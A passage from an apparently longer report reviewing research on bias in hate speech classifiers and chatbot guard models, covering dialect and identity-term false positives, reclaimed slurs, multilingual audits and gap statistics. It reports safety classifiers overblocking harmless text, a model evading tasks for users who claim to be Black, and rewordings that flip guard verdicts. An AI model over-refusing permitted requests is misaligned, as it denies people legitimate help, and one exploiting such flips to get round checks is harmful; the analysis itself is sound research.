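A classifier can also apply the bias to posts it has never seen. Suppose a certain spelling appears in every post in the dialect and in no others. The odds of an "offensive" label are 0.37 / 0.63, or 0.59, for posts with the spelling and 0.145 / 0.855, or 0.17, for posts without it, so the spelling multiplies the odds by about 3.5. If the rest of a new post suggests a 30 percent chance that it is offensive, the spelling raises that chance to about 60 percent. A classifier with a 50 percent threshold then flags the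 post because of its dialect.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this, because developers usually set aside part of the labelled data for testing, and those labels contain the same mistakes. The classifier in the last row of the table would get a perfect score on such a test.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Training data can mislead a classifier even if every label is right. Jigsaw, a Google unit, found that early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the 127,820 training comments, where "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall.

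The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments and 0.5 percent of all comments in the training data. About 9.6 percent of the comments in the test sample were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, more than half of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58). Commenters often used the word as an insult, and the classifier saw too few harmless uses to learn to tell them from insults.

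To measure the effect, the researchers put different identity terms into the same sentence templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated a false positive rate for each term t and added up the distances from the overall rate:

false positive gap = sum over t of |FPR − FPR(t)|

A classifier that treated all the terms alike would score zero. The test doesn't require information about who wrote a comment, which platforms often lack. But it only detects bias linked to the listed words, so it would miss bias against a dialect's grammar or spelling.

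### Two studies of African American English

In 2019 two teams measured dialect bias in Twitter datasets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. Neither team knew the race of most of the writers, so both used an earlier statistical model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English (AAE). That model was trained on tweets with known locations and census data on who lived there.

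*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) focused on two datasets, of about 25,000 and about 100,000 tweets. The likelihood that a tweet was in African American English (AAE) correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (r = 0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the first classifier flagged 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26.0 percent of AAE tweets as abusive and 4.5 percent of white-aligned ones.

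The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned ones (87.5 percent). With a false positive rate of 46.3 percent, that accuracy is possible only if annotators labelled at least 88 percent of the AAE test tweets offensive. Otherwise, the false positives alone would have exceeded the 5.7 percent error rate. The false positive rate was therefore measured on a small part of the test data. It also excludes inoffensive tweets that both the annotators and the classifier labelled offensive, so the true rate could be higher.

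Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets. The first gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, compared with 18.5 percent for white-aligned tweets. The second gave average probabilities of 24.6 and 11.4 percent of being "abusive". The often repeated finding that AAE is up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive comes from these results, which describe the output of classifiers rather than the decisions of annotators or platforms. The first classifier's ratio was smaller, about 1.5, on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey.

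Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on five datasets and ran them on samples from 1.1 million AAE-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. The table shows each classifier's most frequent kind of flag.

| Label and size of the training data | AAE-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (24,783 tweets) | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
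| Abusive (91,951 tweets) | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Sexist, labelled by activists (6,909 tweets) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Sexist, labelled by researchers (16,849 tweets) | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Harassment (20,360 tweets) | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

The largest ratio came from a dataset that Davidson and Weber had themselves helped to build two years earlier.

Nobody had labelled the tweets in this comparison, so the table shows flag rates rather than false positive rates. Some of the gap could reflect a real difference in how often the two groups wrote abusive tweets. Sap and colleagues' results on their 56 million tweets have the same weakness, because the researchers assumed that neither dialect is more toxic on average.

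Davidson and colleagues also compared only tweets that contained the same suspect word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 7.4 percent of AAE-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7 percent of white-aligned ones. Differences in how often the two groups use that word cannot explain this gap, though other words in the tweets might.

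### What annotators bring to a label

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would judge AAE differently if they knew they were reading it. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different crowdworkers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the tweet and the writer's likely race.

Workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5 percent of ratings when they had no extra information, 33.1 percent when they knew the dialect, and 30.1 percent when they knew the writer's likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, only information about race made a statistically significant difference.

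The experiment shows that annotators can label the same text differently when they have more context, but it doesn't show that they came to understand the dialect. The instructions also told them that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some may just have followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the annotators were white.

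*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined whether annotators' beliefs affect their ratings. In one study, 641 people rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). They also tended to rate AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was very weak (r = 0.09). Squaring the correlations shows that these beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts and less than 1 percent for AAE posts.

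White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but the annotators' race again made no difference. On this evidence, hiring more Black annotators would not by itself correct the labels. Annotators who know the dialect well might do better, but Sap and colleagues did not measure how well their annotators knew it.

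### Insults as a form of friendliness

Members of some groups insult one another as a way of being friendly, which linguists call mock impoliteness. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) describes how LGBTQ people use it to cope with hostility. The researchers ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts were rated more toxic than those of white nationalists.

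Comparing average scores reveals a problem with the ranking. If friendly insults score higher than politely worded racism, a platform cannot set a threshold that removes the racism and leaves the insults alone. The comparison doesn't show how many posts a platform would wrongly remove, because that depends on its threshold.

### HateCheck

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where it is used to check one specific ability at a time. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests. Eighteen cover different ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as a sentence that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it.

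The test set has 3,728 short cases, most of them made from templates so that each of seven targeted groups appears equally often. Five trained annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped any case where fewer than four agreed with the intended label. This check avoids much of the uncertainty about labels in the Twitter studies.

The researchers tested four classifiers. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, which they trained on the same two Twitter datasets that Sap and colleagues had examined in 2019. The other two were Perspective and SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service. The four classifiers correctly classified between 18.5 and 39.5 percent of the cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use in a friendly or neutral way. They correctly classified 98 to 100 percent of the cases with harmless swearing.

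| Classifier | Hateful slurs flagged | Reclaimed slurs flagged | Harmless swearing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller dataset | 60.4% | 60.5% | 1% |
| BERT, larger dataset | 41.0% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | 2% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | 0% |

All four classifiers flagged the reclaimed uses at least as often as the hateful ones. SiftNinja caught only 9 percent of all hateful cases in HateCheck, yet it flagged four in five reclaimed slurs. The hateful and reclaimed tests use different mixes of slurs, which may explain part of the difference, and the reclaimed set has only 81 cases built around five words. Results varied greatly by word. The BERT model trained on the smaller dataset classified 89.5 percent of the cases with the reclaimed n-word correctly, while the other three classifiers got none right.

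The results on swearing show that a classifier can learn that an offensive word has harmless uses. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that training data contain plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. This is consistent with the problems of keyword sampling and mislabelling, since annotators who misread a reclaimed slur label a useful harmless example as harmful.

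HateCheck can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but cannot prove that it is fair. A high score on 81 short sentences is weak evidence of how it handles long conversations or a dialect's grammar. Some of the tests also don't carry over to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services, including Perspective, and found that the problem of false positives had persisted.

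### Remedies that move the error

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix their classifier by adding harmless training examples. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms, choosing lengths that matched the comments where the imbalance was worst. The false positive gap fell by 29 percent, while adding the same number of random passages slightly increased it. The gap in miss rates also shrank, and overall performance hardly changed. Most of the false positive gap remained, however, and the method requires developers to know in advance which words cause false positives and to have enough harmless text that uses them.

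Removing a single word from the data is less effective. When Sap and colleagues excluded every tweet containing the reclaimed n-word from the larger dataset, the correlation between AAE and the label "hateful" dropped from 0.14 to 0.05, but the correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.355 to 0.376. Other words and spellings still distinguished the dialect, and annotators had labelled many of the remaining AAE tweets abusive.

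Splitting a category can similarly shift the error. The smaller dataset separated "hate speech" from "offensive" language so that annotators would not have to call every rude tweet hateful. AAE then had almost no correlation with hate speech (r = −0.06) but a much stronger one with offensive language (r = 0.42). Speakers of the dialect therefore benefit if a platform removes only hate speech, but they lose as many posts as before if it removes both categories.

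Better labels address the cause more directly, but the evidence suggests they only partly solve the problem. Telling annotators the dialect reduced the share of "yes" ratings by about a fifth. If wrong labels in the invented example fell by the same proportion, the classifier's false positive rate for the dialect would drop from 30 to about 23 percent, still far above the 5 percent for other posts. Expert annotators may not solve it either, since the classifier trained on activists' labels called AAE-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

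Developers can also give the classifier an estimate of each post's dialect, so that it can learn that a word means different things in different communities. This works only if the labels are right. In the invented training set, 37 percent of the posts in the dialect are labeled "offensive", so a classifier given the dialect would reproduce the annotators' bias more precisely.

A separate, higher threshold for the dialect would reduce wrong flags without relabelling. Suppose the classifier from the example catches 90 of the 100 harmful posts in the dialect at its usual threshold, but only 55 at a threshold high enough to lower the false positive rate to 5 percent. The false positive rates would then be equal, but 45 percent of the abuse in the dialect would get through. Much of that abuse may target other speakers of the dialect, so the people who gain from fewer wrong flags would also lose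 protection. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure both kinds of error together for each language community.

Separate thresholds also depend on guessing each writer's dialect, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. Many African Americans don't write in AAE, or do so only in some settings, and some people who use it are not African American.

### Meta's higher threshold

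In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its automated systems would need much higher confidence before removing a post. For less severe violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes.

In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Prevalence, the estimated share of content views that involve material against Meta's rules, stayed about the same for most categories but rose for two on Facebook. Bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, which Meta attributed to a surge in such posts in March. Violent and graphic content went from 0.06–0.07 percent to about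 0.09 percent, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

A higher threshold should produce roughly this pattern of fewer wrong removals and somewhat more harmful content. The drop in wrong removals doesn't show that the classifiers became more accurate, because a company that removes half as many posts with the same precision also halves its wrong removals. Meta also loosened its hate speech rules in the same month, so some posts that had counted as violations no longer did.

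Meta's figures are not broken down by dialect. If a higher threshold halved wrong flags for everyone, the false positive rates in the invented example would fall from 30 and 5 percent to 15 and 2.5 percent. Far fewer harmless posts in the dialect would be removed, but they would still be flagged at six times the rate of other harmless posts.

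## Whether guard models repeat the bias

Most of the classifiers in those studies are older and simpler than the guard models that companies now put around chatbots. But guard models released since 2024 make some of the same mistakes. They flag many harmless sentences that quote an insult or name a minority, and in some languages they miss most of the hate speech that contains no offensive words. Researchers have tested guard models much less on dialects of English.

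### Harmless look-alikes in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five systems that anyone can download. One is a keyword list that flags any text containing an offensive word, and another is a multilingual toxicity classifier. The other three are guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

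The test cases came from HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, which together cover English and ten other languages. Between 882 and 973 cases per language were harmless but resembled hate. About 140 per language were hateful but contained no slur, swear word or explicit insult. A system that relies on offensive words to detect hate should do badly on both kinds. The guard models ran on all the hateful cases and, in most languages, on a sample of about 420 harmless ones.

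The English results were as follows.

| System | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Ranking quality (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The guard models caught far more hate than the older systems, but they still flagged 26 to 61 percent of the harmless cases. The Qwen3Guard figures count only the label "unsafe". An operator that also blocked everything the small version labeled "controversial" would block 78 to 85 percent of the harmless cases in ten of the languages.

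These rates are a poor guide to how often guard models block ordinary users, because the harmless cases are deliberately difficult. The researchers also used the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. A bare sentence that repeats a slur is an odd request, and some of the flags may result from that policy rather than from a misinterpretation of the sentence.

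### How the systems compare with native speakers

The researchers also measured how well each system ranked the cases, regardless of its threshold. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a person who only answers yes or no, with ties counting as half, it works out as

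AUC = (share of hateful cases caught + share of harmless cases allowed) / 2

This allows a comparison between the systems and the native speakers who labelled the same cases for the test sets. Individual annotators scored between 0.70 and 0.99, depending on the language.

At its usual threshold, PolyGuard caught 99.3 percent of the hateful English cases and allowed 39.3 percent of the harmless ones, an average of 69 percent. Its AUC was much higher, at 0.87, so an operator could remove many of the wrong flags by raising the threshold, though PolyGuard would then miss some more hateful cases. Raising the toxicity classifier's threshold would achieve little, because it was barely better than chance at ranking hateful cases above harmless ones.

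Across five systems and eleven languages, the system ranked the cases reliably worse than the annotators did in 51 of 55 system-language pairs. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the annotators were easier to match because they called 55 percent of the harmless cases hateful. The other exception, PolyGuard in Dutch, scored 0.85 against 0.90 for the annotators, a difference that chance could explain. The English annotators were the hardest to match, because HateCheck includes only cases on which most annotators agreed. Without English, the system still did reliably worse in 46 of the remaining 50 pairs.

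All three researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which makes software to detect harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises the company. They did not test Tuteliq's own product, and they released their code and every system's output. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the systems may have been trained on some of its cases, which would have inflated their scores.

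### Larger models and the worst-served languages

The two larger guard models ranked cases much better than the small one in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, as it often is online.

| Language | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard | Native annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine languages | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
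| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63 percent of the hateful cases in Arabic and 77 percent in romanised Hindi, compared with 9 to 24 percent in the other languages. PolyGuard was no better at ranking the Arabic and romanised Hindi cases, although its training included both languages. Average scores improved clearly from the small model to the larger ones, so an operator who compared only averages would not notice that speakers of these two languages gained almost nothing.

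False positive rates alone would also have been misleading. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but only because they flagged fewer cases of every kind. The keyword list's Hindi entries are in a different script, so it flagged no harmless cases and missed every hateful one. The romanised script itself does not prevent detection, since the toxicity classifier missed only 19 percent of the hateful Hindi cases and ranked them better than any guard model did.

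None of these eleven languages is short of digital text by world standards. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guard models in ten African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The work began with difficult questions from a project involving 155 African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts. GPT-5 wrote rules for answering each question, and other models wrote conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke the rules. Google Translate then produced the African-language versions.

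When both the rules and the conversations were in an African language, Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 50 in English to 38 and Qwen3Guard's from 64 to 42, while PolyGuard's rose slightly, from 58 to 61. These models apply their makers' fixed policies instead of the test's rules, which may explain why they did poorly even in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply whatever rules the operator supplies. Its 20-billion-parameter version fell from 97 to 78, and its 120-billion-parameter version from 95 to 52. They scored 85 and 81 when the conversations were translated but the rules stayed in English, so operators may get better results by keeping their rules in English.

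Machine translation may have caused some of these failures. Native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages, and the researchers relied on automatic quality scores for the rest.

Regional varieties of a major language can cause similar problems. On prompts from Taiwan, Chu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 missed 43.6 percent of the unsafe ones and flagged 2.6 percent of the harmless ones. About 69 percent of the misses were mock questions, a habit of Taiwanese internet forums, in which the writer insults someone while pretending to ask for information. Qwen3Guard's weakness, on its strict setting, was flagging harmless prompts. Of its 21 false positives, 18 concerned politics, including a request for a neutral statement in the voice of Taiwan's president.

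Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 further on about 16,000 local prompts. Its miss rate fell to 6 percent and its false positive rate to 0.2 percent. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the model would probably do worse on prompts from other sources.

### Reclaimed slurs

The four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested with HateCheck in 2020 flagged most friendly uses of slurs. In November 2026, Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* tested whether four newer moderation systems do the same: OpenAI's moderation model, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. The test used 300 real and artificial posts, 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and in about 59 percent of posts the majority considered the slur reclaimed.

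Chance and Chang measured agreement between the systems and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the moderation systems and the four general language models tested. Agreement was highest on the sexist slur. On the n-word, kappa was negative for every system except Llama 3, a general model, which reached 0.04.

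WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the homophobic slur at high rates, and the stated reason was "hate" for both friendly and hostile posts. OpenAI's model often gave reclaimed uses high scores for harassment or hate, yet many hostile uses of the sexist slur scored close to zero for hate. Chance and Chang describe this model as producing only scores but also report written verdicts from it, so the scores are the safer evidence.

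ShieldGemma takes its policy as written text, so Chance and Chang tried adding a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. The model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell for hostile uses as well as reclaimed ones, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. For the n-word, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.13 for hostile uses and 0.15 for reclaimed ones. Adding the statement therefore worked much like raising the threshold for flagging posts, and it probably let more real abuse through.

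The comparison put the guard models at a disadvantage because they received only the post, while the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group in question. A human moderator without that information might also have mistaken some of the friendly uses for attacks.

### Sentences that name a group

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guard models for bias in how they treat text about different groups. Developers use pretraining filters to remove unwanted text before training a language model. The guard models were Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge. The researchers collected 72,659 sentences from web pages that at least one of the filters had flagged, then compared how often the guard models flagged sentences about each group.

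| Group mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Non-binary people | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Western Europeans | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

Here Qwen3Guard's figures include sentences it labeled "controversial". The filters differed more from one another. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people, while a list of slurs flagged 3.5 and 5.7 percent, respectively.

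The sentences were not labelled, so these flag rates don't measure how many flags were mistaken. The groups may also appear in different kinds of text. The list of sexual words flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of those sentences may come from pornography or advertisements for it, which a guard model could reasonably flag.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those the guard models flagged. The sample included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the overall share of wrong flags. The students were also judging whether each text should stay in a training collection, which is a poor guide to what a chatbot should write. For example, they kept some advertisements for sex work so that sex workers would be represented.

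Sensitivity to a group's name can also protect that group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that two of three language models refused hateful requests about transgender people more often than those about men.

Hartmann and colleagues used labelled data in their audit of five commercial moderation services. Between March and August 2024, they sent the services more than five million queries, using four datasets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Two of the datasets, ToxiGen and HateXplain, produced nearly opposite errors. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written text with implicit hate, while HateXplain consists of short posts with explicit hate.

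| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | HateXplain: harmless flagged | HateXplain: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful, because the researchers also give an accuracy of 70.3 percent, which on a balanced dataset implies a miss rate of about 54 percent.

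Google's service did worst on some groups. It labeled 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people toxic, though half of the 400 were harmless. Like Dixon and colleagues, Hartmann and colleagues swapped group names within otherwise identical sentences. Replacing the name of a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24.

### Testing the idea of a shared cause

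Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they classify a message by its words and surface form instead of by what it does. Their example is a message asking a child to keep a chat secret from a parent. The message may be a step towards abuse if it comes from an unknown adult, or it may concern a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. A system that uses only the words has to treat both cases the same way.

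The most direct support comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who estimated how much each word contributed to the services' mistakes. Names of groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", raised the scores of harmless texts above the threshold, while pleasant words such as "lucky" and "health" helped keep hateful texts below it. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, the keyword list caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false positives.

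If the two errors share a cause, they might be expected to affect the same languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured this overlap, which they call coupling, by ranking the eleven languages by the share of harmless cases flagged and again by the share of hateful cases missed, then correlating the two rankings. A coupling of +1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed, so that the languages with the most wrong flags have the fewest misses.

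For the keyword list it was −0.91. The list covers some languages far better than others, and a longer list flags more of both hateful and harmless text, so its length acts as a threshold that differs by language. In English, the list flagged 53 percent of the harmless cases and missed 61 percent of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged 4 percent of the harmless cases and missed all of the hateful ones. When the researchers put very common words back into the English list, wrong flags rose to 70 percent and misses fell to 46 percent.

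The toxicity classifier's coupling was −0.73, for a related reason. Its threshold was 0.5 in both languages, although its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. Separate thresholds could even out the errors between languages, but they would not improve its poor ranking of cases by harm.

For the small Qwen3Guard, coupling was −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero: with only eleven languages, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0.4. The model flagged between 40 and 50 percent of the harmless cases in ten of the eleven languages, so this rate varied little, while the miss rate ranged from 15 percent in English to 72 percent in romanised Hindi. Low coupling means only that no single setting determined which error each language got, not that the model understood the messages.

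Only PolyGuard seemed to flag harmless cases and miss hateful ones most often in the same language. It flagged 69 percent of the harmless Arabic cases, more than in any other language, and missed 16 percent of the hateful ones, compared with at most 6 percent in the nine languages other than romanised Hindi. But the researchers calculated that PolyGuard's false positive rates varied no more across languages than chance would produce, so only the higher miss rate in Arabic is well supported.

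The evidence supports a weaker version of the thesis. A system that cannot separate harmful from harmless text in some variety of language will both flag harmless text and miss harmful text, and its threshold or vocabulary determines which error is more common. Training on local data reduced both errors in Taiwan, as this version predicts. But reliance on surface form is only one possible reason for poor separation. The guard models may be weak in Arabic or romanised Hindi, and a broad policy can produce wrong flags even when the model interprets the text correctly.

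Sabadin and colleagues have not shown that a system designed to recognise behaviour would treat languages more equally. They say this cannot yet be checked because there are no test sets with matched examples of grooming, coercion and fraud.

### Measuring a gap between groups

A comparison of groups needs the false positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, a measure of how well the model's scores rank harmful text above harmless text within each group, and an estimate of how large a gap chance would produce.

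Suppose a classifier treats ten groups identically and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless cases in each. If a researcher tests 100 cases per group, each measured rate will vary around 10 percent with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. Among ten such measurements, the highest exceeds the lowest by about 3.1 standard deviations on average. The researcher should therefore expect a gap of about 9 points between the best- and worst-served groups, although the classifier is perfectly even-handed. Sabadin and colleagues' simulation gives 9.2 points. In general,

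expected gap by chance ≈ k × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true error rate, n is the number of cases per group, and k is about 1.1 for two groups, 2.3 for five, 3.1 for ten and 3.7 for twenty. With ten groups and 400 cases each, the chance gap is still 4.6 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 20 percent instead of 10, a test needs about 200 cases per group, and for 15 percent instead of 10 it needs about 800.

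The bootstrap, the usual way to put a margin of error around a result, doesn't work for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. That gap can never be negative, so the interval excludes zero even when there is no true gap. Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. The researcher shuffles the language labels among the test cases and recalculates the gap, repeating this thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. The shuffle has to keep cases from the same template together, because a system that misjudges one is likely to misjudge the rest.

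For the larger Qwen3Guard, false positive rates ranged from 19.9 percent in romanised Hindi to 31.1 percent in Polish. This gap of 11.2 points is slightly smaller than the 11.6 expected by chance. The gap in its miss rates was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. The model's miss rate therefore varies by language, but the test gives no good evidence that its false positive rate does.

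Rankings from smaller tests also require caution. In the fully translated version of *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi and colleagues report an average error rate of 44 percent in Nyanja and 24 percent in Swahili, but the Nyanja test had only 39 entries, and a rate based on so few has a standard deviation of up to 8 percentage points.

### Dialects of English and the laboratories' classifiers

None of these audits measured a guard model's false positive rate on African American English. The n-word results come closest, but they cover one word, not the dialect's grammar or spelling.

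Hartmann and colleagues sorted a sample of the commercial services' false positives by hand. They attributed 7 percent of Amazon's and OpenAI's to dialect, 6 percent of Microsoft's, 5 percent of Perspective's and 1 percent of Google's. These are shares of the errors, not the rates at which the services flagged posts in a dialect. If such posts made up 7 percent of the false positives, their false positive rate would be 3.5 times the average if they were 2 percent of the harmless texts, but equal to the average if they were 7 percent.

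Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, tested whether language models themselves refuse more often when users write in a dialect. They gave Google's Gemma 3 about 2,200 sentences to complete under each of several conditions. When the instruction was in standard English and said nothing about the user, the model evaded the task 95 times. It did so 116 times when the instruction was in African American English and 16 times when it was in Singlish (Singaporean English). When the user claimed to be Black, it evaded the task 630 times, often by asking for the full prompt. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family never refused.

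African American English produced slightly more evasions than plain standard English did, so the drop from 630 came from leaving out the statement about race. The drop therefore doesn't support Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect gets past the model's safeguards. The researchers also used the dialect only in a short instruction, which they wrote with a language model's help, while the sentences to be completed came from Wikipedia. The experiment provides little evidence about people who write whole conversations in a dialect, and none about separate guardrails.

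The audits also leave out the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use against weapons and cyberattacks, and the results on hate speech may not apply to them. The meaning of an insult depends on who says it, but instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous in any dialect. The words that make a biology question look suspicious are mostly technical rather than dialectal. Anthropic also uses model-generated training examples, which avoid the crowdworkers' mislabelling that biased older classifiers.

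Bias could still enter in other ways. Generated examples may contain little African American English, Singlish or Indian English, and a classifier can score unfamiliar text too high or too low. Someone who describes a laboratory task informally may leave out the cues that mark a question as coursework. The results for Arabic and romanised Hindi also suggest that missed harm could be the more serious problem.

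Detecting dialect bias in ordinary traffic would take a very large sample. If a system wrongly blocked 0.05 percent of harmless requests in one dialect and 0.1 percent in another, a researcher would need about 47,000 harmless requests in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing with borderline biology questions would take a much smaller sample. If the system blocked 5 percent of them in one dialect and 10 percent in the other, about 430 per dialect would be enough. Even fewer would be needed if speakers of each dialect wrote their own versions of the same questions.

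## Rewording a request and the limits of reading surface form

A classifier can give different verdicts on two texts that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) calls it a label flip when a rewording keeps the meaning but moves the score across the threshold. In one example, a guard model scored two harmless refusals on a scale where scores above 0.5 count as safe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, so the model labelled the second refusal unsafe.

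Flips occur because developers train classifiers to reproduce labels, and ordinary training does not require texts with the same meaning to get the same score. A classifier learns which words and patterns accompanied each label in its training data. If the word "unsafe" appeared mostly around harmful text, the classifier may also score a refusal that contains it as harmful. The two scores are 3.9 and −0.4 as logits, a shift of 4.3, with the threshold at 0. A text that started at 1 would flip after about a quarter of that shift, so texts near the threshold flip most easily.

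### Early tests of toxicity filters

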